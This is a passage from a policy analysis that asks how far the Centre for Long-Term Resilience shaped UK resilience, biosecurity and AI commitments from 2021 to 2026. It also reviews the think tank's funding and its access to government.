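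CLTR also objected that the government consistently treated AI as an opportunity for innovation. It wanted ministers to recognise the risks as well, especially in disinformation, cyberattacks and the security of critical infrastructure. The Refresh does not entirely support this complaint. Among the changes since 2021, it named AI as an area where wider access to technology was creating "an increased ability to threaten, harm and damage countries, societies and individuals". It also promised that the government would improve its understanding of new national security risks from science and technology, and help shape international rules on AI.

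But these passages led to few commitments. The pages on disinformation and cyber security do not mention AI, and the task force's stated purpose was to build capability. The Refresh discusses people using AI to harm others, but not accidents or the possibility that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended, both of which *Future Proof* had covered. CLTR was therefore right that the government's plans for AI were almost all about opportunity, although it was wrong to imply that the government had seen no risks.

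Some of the other criticisms were stronger. CLTR found that the government had not explained how it would identify vulnerabilities, what it would do about them or how much it would spend. CLTR proposed comparing each risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it, then giving named owners a deadline for filling the gaps. It also feared that "security through resilience", the government's name for its new approach, would lead ministers to see every risk as a matter of national security. There are some grounds for this fear, since the Refresh's chapter on resilience devotes far more space to small boats crossing the Channel than to biological risks.

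CLTR's complaint that adaptive capacity was missing was less fair. The strategic cycle was an attempt to provide it, though the government gave few details of how it would work.

### What happened to the commitments after March 2023

Under the new method, the 2023 National Risk Register described 89 risks, compared with 38 in the 2020 edition. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), CLTR welcomed this openness and reported that the period for assessing non-malicious risks had grown from two years to five. CLTR wanted officials to look 15 to 25 years ahead when assessing chronic risks.

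CLTR also found that the pandemic scenario still used figures from a 2011 influenza plan, in which 4% of people with symptoms needed hospital treatment and 2.5% of cases were fatal. Government modellers had advised in 2018 that officials could not rule out a deadlier pandemic. Hilton, Ord and Belfield had criticised the old NSRA for relying on past events in this way, and the new method had not fully corrected the fault. The register did not list AI among its acute risks, although the government had proposed a central team to monitor AI's dangers.

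The Biological Security Strategy followed on 12 June 2023. It aimed to make the UK resilient by 2030 to a range of biological threats, including pandemics, weapons and accidents (Dowden, *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, 2023). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the government said it was updating the framework of a 2018 strategy and making leadership and accountability clearer (Cabinet Office, *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, 2023).

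CLTR came closest to getting its three lines of defence in biological security policy. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed a lead minister, a senior official to oversee the work and a responsible department for each of 15 outcomes. They also welcomed an external advisory board, which they described as an audit function in line with *Future Proof*. But an advisory board is much less independent than an institute that answers to Parliament, and this one had not yet done any auditing when they wrote. They could not tell whether the government's advertised £1.5 billion a year was new money.

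Two years later the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) described several results that resembled requests in *Future Proof*:

- A Biological Security Leadership Council, later renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, had brought together experts from industry, academia and think tanks.
- On the panel's recommendation, the government had published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The guidance was voluntary, but ministers had the option of putting it into law.
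- Ten National Health Service trusts were using metagenomics to detect respiratory disease, and up to 30 were due to do so.
- A unit in the Cabinet Office was coordinating the strategy.

The government did not list the external board among these achievements, though it did describe a group of departmental chief scientific advisers who gave the lead minister expert advice and assurance. These advisers have useful knowledge, but they work for the departments whose plans they assess.

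The foundation model task force changed more than any other commitment in the Refresh. In November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make them safer. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then its work was much closer to the stress-testing and safety research that *Future Proof* had asked for than to the task force's original purpose. In 2025 the government reported that it had a permanent capability to evaluate how advanced AI might help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and linked this work to the institute.

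The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the Biological Security Strategy and most of the approach to resilience, and set up a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council. In January 2025 a minister said the government was considering "greater external challenge" to the national risk assessment (Hansard, *National Resilience and Preparedness*, 2025). The Refresh had presented outside challenge as part of the new method almost two years earlier, so the new ministers evidently thought there was too little of it.

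The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. McFadden (2025), the minister in charge, announced it together with an analysis of chronic risks, the separate assessment that the Refresh had promised. But the plan kept the lead department model. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, one speaker objected that spreading responsibility among departments made the response uneven and left nobody in charge. Ord and colleagues had made a very similar argument in 2021.

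In its first annual report on the plan, the UK Government (2026) again said that clear accountability came from the lead department. It had appointed five Chief Resilience Officers, but they worked with local emergency planners and had no authority over ministers. Officials now assessed the likelihood of a risk over the next two to five years, and expert panels with independent chairs reviewed the results. The report describes one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and does not mention the several scenarios promised in 2023. Officials may still use several, but the report's wording is close to that of the system CLTR's associates had criticised.

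By 2026 the government no longer described AI mainly as an opportunity. It listed AI among the country's longer-term challenges, with large risks to jobs, the economy and social trust, and warned about deepfakes and cyberattacks. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government's second progress report on biosecurity, covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats and promised faster work on defences against biological attacks planned with AI. Ministers also called biological resilience a key objective of their 2025 National Security Strategy. The government had kept the Refresh's main commitments on biosecurity and greatly expanded its work on AI, but five years after *Future Proof* it still had no Chief Risk Officer or independent institute to check departments' plans.

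## How much of this can be credited to CLTR

A search found nobody who credits CLTR with specific wording in the 2021 review or the Refresh. CLTR's supporters point instead to other documents, mainly the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. Most of these claims come from CLTR, people who worked with it, or a donor adviser that relied on its account.

### Claims about other government documents

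Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes the broadest claims. Its August 2023 profile, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, recommends CLTR to donors and credits it with a "proven track record" of influencing UK policy. The profile lists contributions to the defence AI strategy, the Biological Security Strategy and changes to the NSRA.

Founders Pledge was making a case for donations, and it seems to have taken much of its evidence from CLTR. Some of the links in its profile survive in an archived copy, Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The links supporting the claim that the government adopted CLTR's recommendations in the two strategies lead to CLTR's own posts.

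Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the defence ministry's AI strategy and were advising the ministry on how to manage the risks of military AI. Their post, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, says that several of the strategy's commitments "reflect our recommendations", including a promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks". This is the best evidence that CLTR affected a government document, because the phrase is unusual for a defence ministry and its advocates had seen drafts.

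But the post does not include their comments on those drafts, so a reader cannot tell which passages changed as a result. The seven authors also came from three organisations: CLTR, the Cambridge institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The ministry did not give them everything they wanted, as they were still asking it to consider the three lines model and to set up an expert panel on extreme risks from AI. The 2021 review had already promised this strategy, so any influence was on how the government carried out the review rather than on its text.

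The claim about biosecurity has a similar basis. Rose and colleagues answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence, then joined a series of roundtables with its biosecurity team. They traced the idea of a Biosecurity Leadership Council to a submission to a 2019 parliamentary inquiry. Bostrom put the idea to the officials running the review the following year. CLTR had also argued for a detailed implementation plan, most recently in the *Financial Times* in February 2023, and the strategy published that June contained one. Officials had therefore heard these requests, but the call for evidence was open to everyone, and Rose and colleagues credited several organisations.

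The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had contributed to *Future Proof*, wrote in *CSER Report May* (2021) that the report had been well received "at the highest levels", but did not say by whom. The National AI Strategy of September 2021, published three months after *Future Proof* had complained of neglect, is one possible sign of this. The government said in it that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) whose aims conflict with ours. Ord and Mercer welcomed the statement in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022), a CSER brief they signed with the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They thought it was the first time the government had said such a thing, but they did not claim to have caused it.

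In its response to the Refresh, CLTR was similarly restrained, listing what it liked and what was missing without suggesting that any passage reflected its advice. It also didn't mention either review when it announced its 2023 annual report, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*. It wrote generally of its "achievements and high-impact activity", thanked its funders and invited new ones. An organisation raising money has good reason to mention its successes, so this omission counts a little against the idea that CLTR shaped the Refresh.

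### The longer horizon of the NSRA

The claim by Founders Pledge about the NSRA is the most closely related to the Refresh. Founders Pledge credits CLTR with helping to extend the NSRA's time horizon from two years to five and to introduce a new exercise to identify chronic risks and the country's vulnerability to them. It does not explain how CLTR contributed to either change.

CLTR did not claim credit for the longer horizon when the government announced it. Its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published in December 2022, described the change as the government's own and noted that it applied only to "some risks". CLTR welcomed the change again in 2023, still without mentioning any role in it. None of the official sources consulted attributes the change to CLTR.

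The government had another source of advice on the subject, the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to the academy's *Building resilience*, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned it to review the NSRA's methodology in January 2021, two months before the 2021 review and almost five months before *Future Proof*. Since the government cited the academy's work in the Refresh, that work is the better-documented explanation for the new method.

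Hilton, Ord and Belfield had criticised the two-year horizon even earlier, in evidence to Parliament in 2020. They may have helped persuade officials that the method needed a review, but nobody has published evidence of this. The new horizon also fell well short of the 15 to 25 years that CLTR wanted for chronic risks.

CLTR has a somewhat better claim to credit for the vulnerability exercise. *Future Proof* had asked for regular vulnerability assessments in 2021. In December 2022 CLTR complained that the Resilience Framework mentioned vulnerabilities without explaining how officials would deal with them, and three months later the Refresh announced a cross-government exercise to identify them. This sequence is consistent with CLTR having had some influence. But officials had evidently taken up the idea before CLTR complained, and they were also dealing with the effects of the pandemic and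 the war in Ukraine. CLTR itself described the Refresh as building on the Framework.

### Other explanations for the two reviews

Covid-19 explains the 2021 review's emphasis on resilience at least as well as CLTR's influence does, and it can also explain the promises on disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and faster vaccines. It is a weaker explanation for the reference to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", because a pandemic was not improbable and was already on the government's list of risks. The academic work on extreme risks is a more plausible influence on that phrase, though officials who had just lived through a disaster could have written it without that work.

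In December 2020, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recommended a national biosecurity centre. Three months later, the 2021 review mentioned an ongoing review of responsibility for biosecurity, and the 2023 Refresh promised a new biosecurity strategy. The committee's report explains both passages at least as well as *Future Proof*, which came out after the 2021 review. But the committee was not wholly independent of CLTR's circle, since the 2022 brief by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer credits the proposal for a centre to the Oxford institute as well as the committee.

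The Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning reported in December 2021, too late for the 2021 review but more than a year before the Refresh. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the committee found that the NSRA neglected risks that develop slowly or are unlikely to occur within two years. It recommended a Chief Risk Officer, an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and a role for independent auditors. Its report also covers official secrecy, the Treasury's spending on risk, and biological security. A Lords committee has more standing with ministers than a small think tank, so its report explains the longer timescales in the Refresh at least as well as CLTR's work does. But Ord, Hilton and the Cambridge institute had all given evidence to the committee, which may have passed their ideas on to the government.

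The government's own foresight work is another explanation for the separate treatment of chronic risks. In July 2022 it published a project page, *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022). A February 2024 update to the page listed antimicrobial resistance, climate change and AI as chronic risks. CLTR had doubts about separating chronic risks from acute ones, so the idea probably did not come from CLTR.

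War and rivalry between states explain why there was a Refresh. According to *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the London defence think tank RUSI, Liz Truss launched it as Prime Minister in September 2022 because of growing competition with countries such as Russia, China and Iran. The same concerns can explain much of the chapter on resilience, including its attention to weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit.

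ChatGPT, which came out less than four months before the Refresh, is the obvious explanation for the foundation model task force. *Our Work* (2024) shows that CLTR was also active on AI in 2022, listing evidence to a government review of computing power in August, policy proposals on AI in September and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI in November. But ministers set up the task force mainly to build the country's AI capability. CLTR wanted them to pay more attention to the dangers, so the Refresh's passage on it would probably have looked different if CLTR had shaped it.

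CLTR's own account is compatible with most of this. On its *About* page, it links progress on resilience by the UK and others to Covid-19 and to advances in AI such as ChatGPT. Even if such events prompt ministers to act, an organisation with proposals ready can still affect what the government does.

### Funding and independence

The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records a "preliminary" grant of $100,000 to CLTR, paid in April 2021, two months before *Future Proof* was published. The fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement, described CLTR's aim as bringing policymakers together with researchers who study the long-run future.

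Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to found the Cambridge institute, gave much more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from him to CLTR, listed as Alpenglow. The fund's announcement for the second half of the year lists another $885,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central charity in the movement, received both sums on CLTR's behalf.

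The fund's support for CLTR had passed $2.8 million by June 2022, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The entry also lists two other donors, citing CLTR's 2022 annual report. A private foundation focused on social responsibility and poorer countries gave more than £1 million, and the Powoki Foundation gave $100,000.

The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records a further $769,000. The largest known grant came after both reviews. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy announced £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations up to a limit (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024).

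A grant is evidence that a donor thought CLTR promising, not that ministers followed its advice. But the funding does raise a question about whose priorities CLTR brings to government. Much of its early money came from people and funds close to effective altruism, and one donor had connections to both CLTR and the institute whose researchers helped write *Future Proof*. Officials who consulted CLTR and its academic associates may have mistaken opinions with a common origin for independent ones.

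On its *About* page, CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan and says it gives government "genuinely impartial thinking". It lists effective altruism as only one of its influences, along with others such as social justice and civil service reform. The grants from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were for general support, so they are not evidence that donors bought particular recommendations. Donors more likely chose CLTR because it already shared their view of which risks mattered most. That is normal for a think tank, but ministers should know it when they weigh the advice.

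### Access and its limits

CLTR and its associates had unusually good access for a group with only nine staff in 2023. Mercer had worked in government and, before that, in the senior management of a leading public affairs consultancy, so he knew how ministers received advice and how outsiders presented it. Ord had advised the centre of government and the Government Office for Science. A Commons committee cited CLTR's evidence while the government was preparing the Refresh, and two departments had invited CLTR staff to help with strategies that followed from the 2021 review.

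The best sign that the group's ideas had reached ministers came in July 2021, the month after *Future Proof* was published. Penny Mordaunt, the Cabinet Office minister responsible, said when opening a call for evidence on the resilience strategy that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of organisations like the Future of Humanity Institute on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. But she did not name CLTR, and Ord's book had already made the Oxford institute's work widely known.

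Much of the other evidence of access concerns work CLTR did after the Refresh, too late to influence the text of either review. CLTR's James Ginns was one of four witnesses in a UK Parliament hearing on resilience on 27 March 2023, two weeks after the government published the Refresh. By spring 2024, according to its own *Our Work* (2024), CLTR had sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. It was also advising the technology department on regulating advanced AI and had briefed Labour representatives on the three lines model. CLTR may well have affected the *Chronic Risks Analysis* that the government published in 2025, although in the foreword the minister credits experts from a range of industries without naming any.

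*Future Proof* came too late to influence the 2021 review, but by the time of the Refresh CLTR had been making its case in public for almost two years. In 2022 Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer were hopeful that the three lines model was "already being explored across Whitehall", but the Resilience Framework did not mention it. CLTR then suggested that the new Head of Resilience might still become something like a Chief Risk Officer, if the post had real powers of oversight and reported to the chairs of both the ministers' sub-committee and an independent institute.

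Ministers did not do this either. They also dropped the reference to catastrophic events that CLTR had asked them to keep. CLTR had access to government, but ministers did not grant its most distinctive requests. Other people were also making most of the requests that ministers partly met.
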